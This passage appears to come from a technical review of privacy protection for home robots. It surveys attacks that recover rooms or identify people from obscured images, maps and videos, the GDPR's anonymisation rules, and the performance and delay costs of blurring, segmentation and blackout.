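Near the middle of the image, some neighbours are in the other half, and their lines run almost parallel to the point's own line. Kim and colleagues show that the attack's answer is a weighted average of the places where the neighbours' lines cross the point's line, with weights of:

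weight = sin²(angle between the two lines)

In the earlier example, both neighbours' lines crossed at right angles, so each had a weight of 1. At an angle of 2 degrees, the weight is about 0.001, the crossing may be far outside the image, and a tiny change in the angle moves the crossing a long way.

Kim and colleagues tested their scheme against the neighbour attack, giving the attacker the correct neighbours for each point. On 7-Scenes with SuperPoint, the attacker's average error was 330 pixels, compared with 6 for random lines and 11 for swapped coordinates. The rebuilt pictures had a PSNR of 7.0 decibels, compared with 13.9 for random lines and 13.4 for swapped coordinates. Their SSIM was 0.44, the same as for swapped coordinates, but they were unrecognisable.

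The scheme clearly defeats this attack, but other attacks might still recover the points. Each line still gives the exact direction from the anchor to the point, so only the distance is missing. The descriptors still show which points are probably neighbours. An attacker who knows the scheme could train a network on matching pairs, as in the attacks on learned scramblers, to estimate the distances. The published tests use versions of the existing attack, so they don't rule this out.

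In one of those tests, the attacker runs the localization server. After working out the camera's position, this attacker knows where the map's points appear in the image and can use them to locate the remaining points, which often belong to people or objects not in the map. The attack revealed nothing meaningful about these people or objects, so the scheme may hide a visitor from the server. But the server also holds an ordinary map of points, so it could use the 2019 attack to draw the room and its furniture as seen from the robot's position.

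It also makes localization less accurate. In six of the seven indoor scenes, the typical position error was 1 to 2 centimetres, about twice that of random lines. On a staircase it was 26 centimetres, compared with 4 for random lines.

### Maps inside a neural network

Another way to avoid storing points is scene coordinate regression, which trains a neural network on a single place. Given an image, the network estimates the 3D position of whatever each pixel shows, and the robot calculates its own position from these estimates. The map consists only of the network's weights, which can take up as little as 4 megabytes. Several papers have described such maps as privacy-preserving by design.

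Nasypanyi, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Weights*, showed that an attacker can recover the shape of a room from this kind of network. The attacker gives the network ordinary photographs unrelated to the place. Because the network has learned only positions in that place, its answers tend to fall on or near real surfaces there. Many individual answers are wrong, so the attacker divides the space into 2-centimetre cubes and keeps those that repeatedly receive answers. After enough photographs, the remaining cubes show the shape of the room.

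An attacker with more access can do better. If they can alter the image features that enter the network, they can add a little noise and discard any answer that changes a lot, since the network is more stable on features like those it saw in training. With the network's weights, they can also adjust the features to make the answers more stable.

Nasypanyi and colleagues measured success with an F1 score, which reaches 100 only if the attacker rebuilds the whole scene and adds nothing false. With points counted as correct within 5 centimetres, the average score on 7-Scenes was 83 for an attacker who could only submit photographs and see the estimated positions, 90 for one who could alter the features, and 94 for one who had the weights. These scores compare the result with what the network had learned about the room rather than with the room itself, so they slightly overstate the attack's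 success if the network's knowledge of the room was incomplete. An attacker with access to the features or the weights could get a good result with a few hundred photographs.

The attack also produced rough colour pictures, with a PSNR of about 15 decibels. Pictures rebuilt from an ordinary map's points score about 16, so storing the map as a network gave little extra protection. But even the weakest attacker in these tests could see the estimated 3D positions. Nasypanyi and colleagues did not test services that return only the camera's position and orientation, and leave them to future work.

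### What a returned position reveals

Even those services can reveal the approximate layout of a scene. In 2023, Chelani and three co-authors found that an outsider could recover it from the camera positions the service returned, as the 2024 paper recounts. A localization service has to return these positions, so no encoding of the map can remove them.

An attacker could send the service a shop's photograph of a common sofa. If the service finds a similar sofa in its map, it may reply with the camera position that would give the same view. The attacker then knows that the home probably has such a sofa and roughly where it stands. By repeating this with photographs of beds, desks and televisions, the attacker could work out the home's furniture layout without seeing the map.

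A provider could limit this by accepting requests only from the household's own robot and refusing long runs of unrelated pictures. These checks would stop a stranger, but not an intruder who has taken over the robot's account and sends the pictures slowly.

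## What can be learned without restoring the image?

An attacker can find out how a home is furnished without seeing it, by sending a localization service pictures of sofas and beds. Similarly, the classifiers that read pixelated digits did not sharpen them first. Sceptics of visual obfuscation regard this kind of inference, which doesn't require restoring the image, as the usual threat. A burglar wants to know when the house is empty, and an advertiser wants to know whether a baby lives there. Neither needs a photograph to find out.

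The sceptics argue that useful data must contain facts. To steer a robot around a table, a planner needs data showing where the table is, and a table with six chairs around it suggests a dining room. Xu and Ayday apply this argument to home robots, where an object's shape and position still reveal information after its name is deleted. Obfuscation can still help when the private fact has little to do with the task, but when the two are closely linked, hiding the fact makes the robot worse at the task.

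### What a floor plan gives away

In September 2026 Xu and Ayday measured such leaks for robots that keep their images and send out only the data a task needs. They used 120 scenes from AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. They trained attack programs on 80 scenes, chose the best programs using another 20, and tested those on the last 20. They assumed an attacker who knew the task, the data format and how the robot had produced the data, but saw nothing that stayed inside the robot.

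For navigation, the robot sent one of three descriptions of the floor it could reach, none of which named any objects:

- a metric map, which gives positions and distances at their true scale
- a normalised map, which keeps the shape of the floor but removes its true size and position
- a graph, which keeps only points and the links between them, without coordinates or distances

The planner reached its goal in all 1,000 trials with each description, and its routes were equally efficient.

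The attackers tried to match each map to the right scene out of 20, to name the type of room, and to say whether the scene contained privacy-sensitive objects. Xu and Ayday scored the last two attacks by macro-F1. For a single class, such as bedrooms, F1 combines precision (the share of "bedroom" answers that are right) with recall (the share of real bedrooms the attacker finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

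Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes. If there are four equally common room types and an attacker always answers "bedroom", precision for bedrooms is 0.25 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.4. The F1 for the other three types is 0, so the macro-F1 is 0.1.

The last column of the table comes from a repeat of the matching test in a second set of homes.

| What the planner receives | Matched to the right home (%) | Room type (macro-F1) | Private objects (macro-F1) | Matched, second set of homes (%) |
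|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric map | 97.0 | 0.736 | 0.928 | 100 |
| Normalised map | 53.2 | 0.479 | 0.412 | 57.3 |
| Graph | 78.2 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 49.7 |
| Nothing (baseline) | 5.0 | 0.100 | 0.444 | 5.0 |

Replacing the metric map with the normalised one nearly halved the matches and did not measurably worsen navigation. In practice, a robot could probably do this by not sharing the true scale and using it to convert the planned route back to real distances.

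The graph leaves out more information than the normalised map, but in the first set of homes the attackers did better with the graph on all three tests, though the margins of error overlap for room type and private objects. The graph has no coordinates, but it keeps the pattern of connections. A kitchen with an island has a loop that a narrow bathroom lacks, and attackers can count loops, dead ends and points. If the points are evenly spaced, their number also reveals the size of the room, which normalising is meant to hide. Xu and Ayday did not isolate the cause of the attackers' better results with the graph.

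The second set was 120 computer-generated houses from ProcTHOR, which can have several rooms. All three descriptions again worked equally well for navigation, and the metric map was again the easiest to match, but the graph was now harder to match than the normalised map. The difference between those two could be chance, but the graph's drop from 78% in the first set to 50% in this one is too large to be. A robot maker therefore cannot assume that the more abstract format is safer, and would have to test each format on homes like its customers'.

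The matching figures do not show that someone could recognise a home from two separate visits, because Xu and Ayday made each query from the stored map by deleting some features and adding noise to the rest. On a real second visit, the chairs would have moved and the robot would have made new mapping errors. The ranking of the formats may also partly reflect how badly the artificial noise damages each one. Both sets of homes were simulated with the same engine, and no physical robot took part. But the attackers saw only one map at a time, whereas a cloud provider might receive a new one after every cleaning.

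A weak attack can make data look safer than they are. Xu and Ayday checked 33 combinations of attack and data format and found that 26 of the attacks had originally used only part of what the robot sent. With the metric map, the original attack on private objects scored 0.405, below the 0.444 baseline of always giving the more common answer. An attack that could use everything in the map scored 0.928, which, given that baseline, works out to one mistake in 20 scenes.

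### Unnamed boxes and hidden targets

The robot represents each obstacle for collision checking as a box with a position and a size but no name. The attackers had to classify 848 boxes into about 90 types of object. They reached a macro-F1 of 0.704, compared with a baseline below 0.002, because many objects have characteristic sizes. For example, a low box two metres long is probably a bed or a sofa.

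Rounding every measurement to one decimal place (the nearest 10 centimetres) cut the attackers' score to 0.556. It also made the collision checks less reliable, lowering their F1 from 1.000 to 0.950. The attackers still named the type of room correctly in all 20 scenes. Their score for private objects rose from 0.844 to 0.928, but with so few scenes, this means only that they made one mistake instead of two.

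In the third task, the robot had to go to a particular object, which it located itself before sending the planner a destination. When it sent the object's name, the attacker could read the name, so the attacker's macro-F1 was 1.000. Sending a target region instead cut that score to 0.077, against a baseline of 0.005. The robot succeeded in 99.5% of trials with either message.

This is the best result in the study, but the planner also needs the layout of the home, which the robot sent along with the target. From the layout, the attackers inferred the room type (0.644) and the presence of private objects (0.913) equally well no matter how the robot described its target. A household could hide that it sent the robot to the medicine cabinet, but the layout could still often reveal that the room was a bathroom.

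### Recognising someone whose face is hidden

Obscured video of people raises the same problem, because people can be recognized by more than their faces. Chen, Thaqi and colleagues tested this in *Generative Video Anonymization* (November 2026), using 50 clips from OpenHumanVid, a large collection of human videos. Their attacker had pictures of a person from the first part of an original clip and had to find that person in the last parts of the altered clips. Random guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

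One recognition network compares general appearance, another is trained to ignore clothing, a third compares faces, and a fourth compares gait, the way a person moves. The table shows how often each network found the right clip.

| Treatment | Appearance (%) | Ignoring clothes (%) | Face (%) | Gait (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 96.2 | 98.4 | 83.0 |
| Synthetic face | 97.5 | 95.2 | 22.4 | 76.6 |
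| Whole body blurred | 78.7 | 85.1 | 68.2 | 61.7 |
| Whole body replaced | 24.5 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 42.6 |
| Whole body greyed out | 6.1 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 21.3 |

Replacing the face hindered the face network but barely affected the two that use the whole body. Even blurring the whole body left most people recognisable. Chen and colleagues' own full replacement method gives each person a new face, body and clothes but deliberately preserves their movements, which is why gait was the best way to recognise people afterwards.

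The altered videos also revealed personal details other than identity. After face replacement, a vision-language model gave the same answers as before about gender, age group, hair and clothing colour 85% of the time, compared with 45% expected by chance.

These tests were easy for the attacker because both parts of a clip show the same clothes in the same place, and the rectangle around each person includes some of the background. Chen and colleagues also used footage from camera glasses worn by visitors to a museum in Vienna, where the view moves more like a robot's. In the original museum video, the appearance network found the right clip in only 29.4% of searches, which shows that recognition is much harder from a moving camera. Replacing the faces did not change that figure, so it gave no protection against this attack.

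The table's low percentages for greying out the whole person are poor evidence of how much the surroundings reveal. The software that looked for people usually failed to find the grey figures, and each failure counted against the attacker. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face has been removed but whose kit and shirt number still identify him, though they left this kind of inference out of their study. A robot's video has an even stronger clue, because the company usually knows whose home it is.

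Clothing alone can be enough to identify someone. *StablePrivacy* (2026) describes a method that replaces the whole body but keeps the type and colour of clothing, and notes the risk that the only person in a dataset who wears a particular colour could be identified by it.

Umair and colleagues tested how much a person's outline reveals. They ran DeepPrivacy2, a program that paints a new person over the original, on footage of 20 people. A simple program that compared only outlines recognised 42.8% of the altered figures and 43.7% of the originals, where chance was about 11%. Covering people with grey rectangles reduced its recognition rate to 17.4%, and a pretrained gait network did no better than chance on the footage with rectangles.

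Skeletons can also reveal a person's identity, even though they record only the positions of 17 points on the body, mostly joints, in each frame. A network trained on walking sequences identified the right person out of 50 in 90% of cases. The stick figures that some privacy cameras draw in place of people contain much the same information.

Umair and colleagues' defence gives every skeleton the same body proportions, then distorts and smooths its movements. A simple program that had not been trained on the altered skeletons identified the right person less than 4% of the time, down from 37% without the defence and close to the 2% expected by chance. That result alone would overstate the protection, because a network retrained on the altered skeletons still identified the right person 26% of the time and had them among its top five guesses 58% of the time.

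### What people are doing

Designers of obfuscation methods often report that software can still recognise activities in the obscured video. That accuracy is useful when the software is meant to call for help after a fall, but it also measures how much an intruder or a curious employee could learn from the video.

Tanwar and colleagues consider video scrambled with Bit-ViP still useful because accuracy falls only modestly when the blocks are small. An attacker could scramble labelled videos with the same method and train the same network on them.

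Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2025), in *Unmasking Performance Gaps*, obscured the people in UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos that includes robberies, assaults and vandalism. They then trained four existing programs to detect abnormal events in each version. For a program called UR-DMU, the AUC (where 0.5 is no better than guessing) was:

| How people appear | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.859 |
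| Blurred | 0.856 |
| Blacked out | 0.851 |
| Replaced by a cartoon-like avatar | 0.848 |
| Encrypted, so that they look like noise | 0.814 |

A second program gave similar results. The other two were less consistent, and one raised false alarms almost constantly when people were blacked out or encrypted. The software that located people also missed some, so part of the accuracy may come from people who were still visible. The programs only had to detect that something unusual was happening, not identify it. Even so, blacking people out made very little difference to the better programs, which could still use outlines, movement and surroundings.

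Obfuscated images can still reveal medical information. Abdulaziz and Bondarev cite work by Mishra and colleagues, who assessed dementia risk from body skeletons and segmentation maps. Removing people's bodies from the data lowered performance only slightly if the background remained.

Even if a home robot blacks out everyone it sees, its video can still show where people were and when. For example, it can show that someone was in bed at noon, or that nobody was home between eight and six.

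### When obscured footage is still personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its definition, which Korff (2025) quotes in *DPO Handbook*, mentions physical and physiological factors as possible identifiers, so body shape and gait can count as well as the face.

*GDPR Recital 26*, as reproduced by DSGVO-Portal, sets the test for whether a person is "identifiable". The test considers all the means that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including singling them out. What is reasonably likely depends on objective factors such as cost, time and available technology.

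The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained this test in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a version released for public consultation in July 2026. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, even without learning their name, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In the guidelines' example, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, so that description identifies them.

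Data is anonymous only if the chance of identifying someone from it is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes rogue employees, criminals, friends and neighbours. If a neighbour could realistically get hold of a robot's video and recognise a blurred woman by her dressing gown and sofa, the video is still personal data.

The guidelines suggest three checks. The data should contain no unique combination of details about one person, and nobody should be able to link them to other records about that person or infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from them. Data are anonymous if they pass all three checks and need further analysis if they fail any. A metric floor plan that an attacker can match to the right home would probably fail the second. The GDPR can apply to such a plan even though it shows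 no people, because information about a house relates to its owner if someone uses it to evaluate or influence that owner.

Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a dispute over comments by former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body, had collected the comments and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them. The comments it passed on were pseudonymised, meaning that they could not be attributed to anyone without additional information.

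According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data are not personal for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them itself when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte could later. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment, which had favoured the SRB, and sent the case back. The ruling concerns the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that it applies equally to the GDPR, because both define personal data in essentially the same way.

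Applied to robots, these rules lead to different answers for different holders of the same footage:

- A maker that stores obscured video under a customer's account holds personal data, however strong the blur, because the account identifies the household.
- A labelling company that works on the maker's instructions is in the same position. The EDPB judges it from the maker's perspective, even if its own staff could not identify anyone.
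- An independent university that receives 16×16 images without account details may hold anonymous data, provided it has no realistic way to identify anyone and is not likely to pass the images to someone who could. The maker would still have to tell its customers about the transfer.

The university's case is harder to make for images than for written comments. A comment may contain no clue to its author once the name is gone, but a picture can still show the person's build, clothes and living room. A contract in which the university promises not to identify anyone would help, but the EDPB says such terms should only complement technical measures.

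The EDPB treats a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data as entirely personal unless the two are handled separately. A few faces left unblurred because the detector missed them could therefore bring a whole collection of robot video under the GDPR. Anonymous footage can also become personal data again as technology improves, so the EDPB recommends checking it periodically. A company that relied on heavy blur before attacks such as Revelio existed would have good reason to recheck its footage.

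A company can still use obscured footage, but it needs a legal basis, must tell people what it does with the data, and shouldn't call the footage anonymous while someone could identify the people in it.

The European Commission proposed adding to the definition of personal data that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, according to the National Law Review. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition in their negotiating position, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They must still negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

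## How much does obfuscation cost the robot?

Obfuscation can make a robot perform worse by degrading the images its software is trained on or the live images it works from, and studies don't always separate these effects. If a company blurs faces only in its training images, the finished robot can still work from sharp ones. This would have been enough to hide the Roomba testers' faces from the labellers. If the robot blurs its live images, or sends only blurred ones to a server, the software has to work from degraded images. It may do especially badly if it was trained on sharp images, because none of them showed people with their heads blacked out.

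Training on images with obscured faces usually reduces performance only slightly. Running on obscured images can have almost no effect on performance or make the robot useless, depending on how the images are obscured and on the task.

### Recognising objects and people

Mahloujifar and colleagues, who showed how to reverse common blurring software, also measured how training on images with obscured faces affects neural networks. They used a detector to find the faces in several standard image collections, obscured them in four ways and trained a new network on each version. The table's ImageNet column shows how often a network correctly named the main object in a photograph. The other two columns give average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, for outlining objects and for dense pose estimation, which matches each pixel of a person to a point on a model of the body's surface.

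| Faces in the training images | ImageNet (%) | Object outlines | Dense pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9 | 35.2 | 63.5 |
| Blurred | 75.0 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| One flat colour | 75.4 | 34.6 | 61.2 |
| Pixelated 4×4 with noise (DP-Pix) | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.4 |
| Blacked out | 75.1 | 34.4 | 61.0 |

ImageNet losses are between 0.5 and 0.9 points, which is unsurprising because few of its categories depend on a face. Dense pose estimation loses up to 2.5 points, since the face is part of the body surface the network has to map.

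Some of these differences may be chance. The researchers also trained MetaCLIP, a network that learns from captioned pictures, on 2.1 billion images. Its accuracy on traffic signs rose by 3.5 points when they blurred faces in the training images and fell by 2.6 points when they blacked them out, although faces have nothing to do with traffic signs. They tested MetaCLIP on unaltered pictures, so those results measure only the effect of obscuring the training images. The researchers don't say whether they also obscured the test images for the tasks in the table, so the table may combine the effects of obscuring both sets.

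For the tasks in the table, blacking out faces lowered performance by at most 0.7 points more than blurring them did, and on ImageNet it lowered performance slightly less. Blurring is also much easier to reverse, so a company has little reason, based on these results, to prefer blurring for a training set.

Obscuring faces hurts performance more when the faces fill more of the picture. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) describes a study in which Hukkelås and a co-author trained networks on obscured images and tested them on originals. Obscuring faces hardly mattered for two collections of street scenes, where faces are small, but significantly hurt performance on COCO, where they are larger and more frequent. Hiding whole bodies caused severe losses on all three datasets, though synthetic replacements did less damage than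 blurring or masking. A robot that hands things to people will see large faces and bodies, so the COCO results are the better guide for it.

Averaging over many kinds of object can also hide a loss that matters for safety. Zhou and colleagues obscured faces and number plates in street scenes. They found that every method except synthetic replacement made segmentation of pedestrians significantly worse, while segmentation of vehicles was largely unaffected. Lee and colleagues found that obscuring people also made networks worse at recognising objects that often appear beside people.

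Stenger and colleagues tested networks trained on ordinary images by giving them obscured ones. The networks were much less accurate at outlining people and locating points on their bodies when the images had been blurred, pixelated, masked, or altered with one of the two synthetic methods tested. Accuracy was highest with the other synthetic method, which uses a diffusion model.

Retraining the network on obscured images doesn't always help. Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher tested this with a network that recognises gender in celebrity portraits. Retraining on blurred faces raised its accuracy on blurred faces from 89.9% to 93.4%, but retraining on blacked-out faces lowered its accuracy on blacked-out faces from 85.5% to 82.8%.

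They also had the network find similar portraits in a collection with obscured faces, and compared its choices with those it made when every face was visible. On a scale where identical choices score 100, the original network scored 73 with pixelated faces, 67 with blurred ones and 31 with blacked-out ones. Retrained networks scored lower, but the researchers point out that the comparison favours the original network because its own earlier choices served as the correct answers. The gap between blur and blackout is more informative. Using blackout instead of blur on training images reduces performance only a little more, but using it on the images the network processes in operation can reduce performance much more if the task depends on the hidden region.

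### Finding the robot's position

The most detailed comparison for a robot task is *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation*, which the Prague group published in April 2026. It tests running on obscured images with software that learned from ordinary ones. The server stores photographs of a place with known camera positions and works out where a new picture was taken in three steps:

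- It compares a numerical summary of the new picture with summaries of the stored ones and selects the 20 most similar.
- A matching network called RoMa finds spots that appear in both the new picture and the selected ones.
- The server calculates the 3D positions of those spots from the stored pictures (local triangulation), then calculates where the camera must have been to see them as it did.

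The group obscured both the stored pictures and the new ones before matching them. Their main test used more than 6,000 stored daytime photographs of the old centre of Aachen and over 1,000 new ones, some taken at night. The table shows the share of new pictures that the server placed correctly to within 0.25 metres and 2 degrees ("close") and to within 5 metres and 10 degrees ("rough").

| Pictures used for matching | Day, close (%) | Night, close (%) | Day, rough (%) |
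|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 84.7 | 67.5 | 98.2 |
| Sensitive objects blacked out | 85.2 | 67.0 | 98.1 |
| Fine segments, borders only | 74.0 | 60.2 | 93.9 |
| Fine segments, random colours | 66.5 | 49.2 | 93.9 |
| Segments coloured by label | 44.7 | 16.2 | 81.1 |
| Light blur (σ of 6.5 pixels) | 71.0 | 48.7 | 96.4 |
| Heavy blur (σ of 12.5 pixels) | 30.0 | 10.5 | 88.3 |
| Pixelation, one tenth of the resolution | 55.1 | 28.3 | 92.8 |
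| Pixelation, one twentieth | 3.5 | 0.0 | 64.1 |

Blacking out sensitive objects barely affected localization accuracy. The software looked for 24 kinds of object, including people, cars, paintings, books and screens. People and cars are poor landmarks because they move around. The loss was also small indoors, where paintings and bookshelves should be good landmarks. In four furnished rooms, the share of images localized to within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees changed by between −1.8 and +0.8 percentage points.

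With heavy blur, the server usually found the right part of the street but not the exact position. An error of up to 5 metres might be acceptable for a delivery robot that only needs to identify which block it is on, but it could place a vacuum cleaner in the wrong room.

With local triangulation, light blur beat the fine borders in three of the four furnished rooms and in five of six larger indoor scenes. For light blur, these indoor results don't support the group's conclusion that segmentation works better than blur in most scenes. But light blur is also the easiest of these operations to reverse, so it gives little protection.

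The group did not measure privacy, because they believe it depends on the user and the application and no single score can capture it. This is reasonable, but it means a robot maker can't use the table to find the most accurate method for a given level of protection. Blackout, for instance, scores best partly because it leaves everything that isn't on the list of 24 objects fully visible.

### Why shape matters more than colour

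To match two pictures, the software needs spots that look similar in both and show the same physical point. The corner of a window frame meets both conditions even in a line drawing. Its colour is less reliable because it changes with the light.

The fine segments show this most clearly. They come from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which doesn't label its regions, so each region got a random colour. The same window might be green in one picture and purple in the next. Drawing only the borders removed these misleading colours and raised the share of close matches from 66.5% to 74.0%, even though the coloured regions contain all the information in the borders.

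Colour can help if it is used consistently. The group also used Mask2Former, a network that gives each region a label from a fixed list. By day, its maps scored 44.7% with one colour per label, 39.0% with borders only and 30.6% with random colours. All three scores are low because Mask2Former tends to treat a whole building as one region, leaving out the windows and doors, whose corners the matching network needs. Finer segments gave better results with both versions of SAM the group tried.

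Heavy blur preserves an object's average colour but spreads its edges over many pixels, so the software can't locate corners exactly. Coarse pixelation also adds false edges at the borders of its blocks. These borders are fixed to the camera's pixel grid, so they move across the scene when the camera moves. The group attributes the poor results of both operations to the loss of clear shapes.

A robot can still localize fairly well without colour and texture, so obfuscation can remove details such as the pattern on a carpet or the colour of someone's eyes. Removing outlines impairs localization more, but keeping them lets an observer recognise a bed or a person.

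### The sharp images behind these results

In the main tests, the server selected the 20 stored pictures using summaries computed from the sharp originals. A user who doesn't want to send a summary of the original would have to summarise the obscured picture instead. The Prague group tested this in an appendix, but used a different method for the final calculation, so the first column below differs slightly from the earlier table. The figures are again for close matches by day.

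| Pictures used for matching | Summary from the original (%) | Summary from the obscured picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive objects blacked out | 82.8 | 82.5 |
| Fine segments, borders only | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Light blur | 65.7 | 63.3 |
| Heavy blur | 19.3 | 8.3 |
| Pixelation, one twentieth | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The fine borders lose almost 20 points and fall behind light blur, though they remain ahead at night. The summarising network was trained on ordinary photographs, which look very different from line drawings. Training it on line drawings might recover some of the loss, but the group did not retrain it.

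The server has to know where each stored picture was taken, and the main tests also relied on sharp pictures for this, because the datasets' creators had calculated those positions from the originals. The group recalculated the positions from obscured pictures to imitate a service that never receives a sharp one. Averaged over four outdoor scenes in Cambridge, the typical error rose from 14 to 24 centimetres with blackout and from 23 to 37 centimetres with fine borders. The errors were much larger in a fifth scene, but the software had trouble reconstructing that scene even from the originals.

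Obscuring only the robot's new pictures worked worse than obscuring the map's stored pictures as well. When the new pictures were line drawings and the stored ones were originals, close matches by day fell to 54.6%, compared with 71.7% when both were line drawings. RoMa was the only matching method that could handle the mixture. Another widely used combination, SuperPoint with LightGlue, dropped from 62.5% to 10.6%. The group suspects that the same corner appears in slightly different places in a photograph and in a line drawing, which biases the calculated position. A company whose robots already use maps made of sharp photographs would therefore need new maps as well as new software.

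Despite these drawbacks, simple line drawings compare well with more specialised methods. In the six larger indoor scenes, fine borders placed an average of 79.6% of pictures within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees, while two methods built around private segmentation maps placed 43.4% and 37.3%. Coordinate swapping was more accurate in Cambridge, with an average error of 12 centimetres compared with 23 for fine borders, but the neighbour attack can recover many of the points that swapping hides.

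### Handling objects near people

A robot arm that works beside a person has to notice where the person's hands are, wait for them and get out of their way. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, June 2026) released 164 hours of recordings for teaching robots to do this. In each recording, an operator controls two robot arms while another person shares the table. The researchers blurred the faces in the public version, so they checked whether blurring made the data less useful.

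They trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, once on the original recordings and once on the blurred ones. They then gave each version 20 attempts at six tasks. An attempt counted as successful only if the robot handled the objects correctly, did its part at the right moment and never hit the person or anything the person was holding.

| Task | What the person does | Successes, original faces | Successes, blurred faces |
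|---|---|---|---|
| Table serving | Lays napkins under dishes that the robot lifts | 19 | 19 |
| Shelf cleaning | Lifts objects so that the robot can dust | 9 | 10 |
| Waste sorting | Sorts bottles while the robot sorts cans | 13 | 14 |
| Box packaging | Packs a second box beside the robot | 17 | 18 |
| Donut serving | Points to a donut | 19 | 19 |
| Food storage | Points to a container | 14 | 15 |

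In each task's 20 trials, the blurred version succeeded as often as the unblurred one, or once more. Collisions, missed gestures and badly timed actions were equally frequent in both. However, the tests were small. Across all six tasks, the robot succeeded in 91 of 120 trials without blurring and 95 of 120 with it, which is still compatible with blurring lowering the true success rate by about seven percentage points.

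Song and colleagues tested both versions under the same protocol and do not mention blurring the live camera's images. The result therefore shows that blurring faces in the training images does little harm to the robot's performance, but not what would happen if the robot also had to work from blurred images. Losing the faces probably wouldn't hurt its performance, since the researchers believe it relies on posture, arm movements and the state of the table.

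Hiding more than the face could be riskier. When the person wore a colour that the robot had not seen in training, average success fell from 75.8% to 65.0%. With people of unfamiliar builds, it fell to 64.2%, and the robot followed their gestures less reliably in the pointing tasks. A live filter that replaces the whole person with a grey rectangle changes their appearance more than new clothing does, so it could cause a larger loss. The robot might still detect that someone is there, but the rectangle would cover the pointing hand and perhaps the container too.

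A company could protect people best by recording its training data with nobody in the room, but the robot would not learn how to behave around people. Song and colleagues trained π0.5 on recordings of the same tasks with and without a person. The version trained without a person did worse when it had to share the table with someone, especially when both were reaching into the same area. In the two tasks with this overlap, the version trained with a person pulled back all 92 times the person's arm entered its workspace. Blurring faces therefore looks like a much better compromise than leaving people out of the recordings.

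The evidence from robots that act on obscured live images comes from simpler tasks. Choi and colleagues' ground robot drove identically whether or not listed objects were concealed, and the Bonn group's robot found furniture only slightly less often with 16×16 images than with sharp ones. Neither robot had to grasp anything or avoid a moving hand, so these results are weak evidence of how obfuscation would affect a robot arm.

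### Delay and computing load

Filtering live images also delays everything the robot does with them. The Prague group timed their operations on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics processor. The last column shows how far a robot vacuum moving at 30 centimetres a second would travel during each delay.

| Operation | Time per picture (milliseconds) | Distance travelled (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation, one twentieth | 19 | 0.6 |
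| Heavy blur | 56 | 1.7 |
| Sensitive objects blacked out | 255 | 7.7 |
| Coarse segments, borders only | 1,120 | 34 |
| Fine segments, borders only | 2,848 | 85 |
| Fine segments, text filtered out | 3,311 | 99 |

The fastest operations either reveal too much or ruin localization. Blackout is a reasonable compromise at about four images a second on an A40 GPU, but a household robot has a much weaker processor and would take longer.

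The fine segments have a more basic problem. The robot sends its pictures to a server because it can't do the localization itself, yet it would have to run SAM, a very large network, before sending anything. If the server ran SAM instead, the robot would have to send it the sharp picture. The group suggests using smaller versions of SAM but did not test localization accuracy with them.

Fine borders also make the server slower, probably because they produce more false matches. With local triangulation, processing all the Aachen pictures took 3 hours 42 minutes (about 13 seconds per picture), compared with 1 hour 36 minutes for the originals. The other method of calculating the position was faster but slowed down by a larger factor, from 24 minutes to 69.

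Line drawings averaged 65 kilobytes, compared with 380 for the original images. On a connection that uploads 5 megabits a second, this would save about half a second per image, much less than the time SAM takes to make each drawing.

How much delay a robot can tolerate depends on the task. A robot vacuum may be able to wait a few seconds for a server to correct its position, because it can track its own movement with its wheels in the meantime, but it can't wait that long to detect a toddler.

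The time limit is easier to estimate for a robot arm. Models such as π0.5 predict a short sequence of movements from each image, and the robot carries out some of them before it takes another image. In the *HABIT* tests, it carried out four movements per image. If it moved at the rate of the recordings, ten steps a second, it needed a new image every 0.4 seconds. On an A40, blackout would fit into that time and fine segments would not, though the model's own computation has to fit as well.

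The robot could make time for a slower filter by carrying out more movements per image. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *PolicyTrim* that this normally lowers success and adds corrective movements, because the later predictions in a sequence are less accurate. With further training, they tripled the number of predicted movements the robot could use and cut the steps needed for a task by about half, without reducing success. They wanted faster robots, but the same training could give a privacy filter more time. However, a robot that looks less often takes longer to notice a hand in its way.
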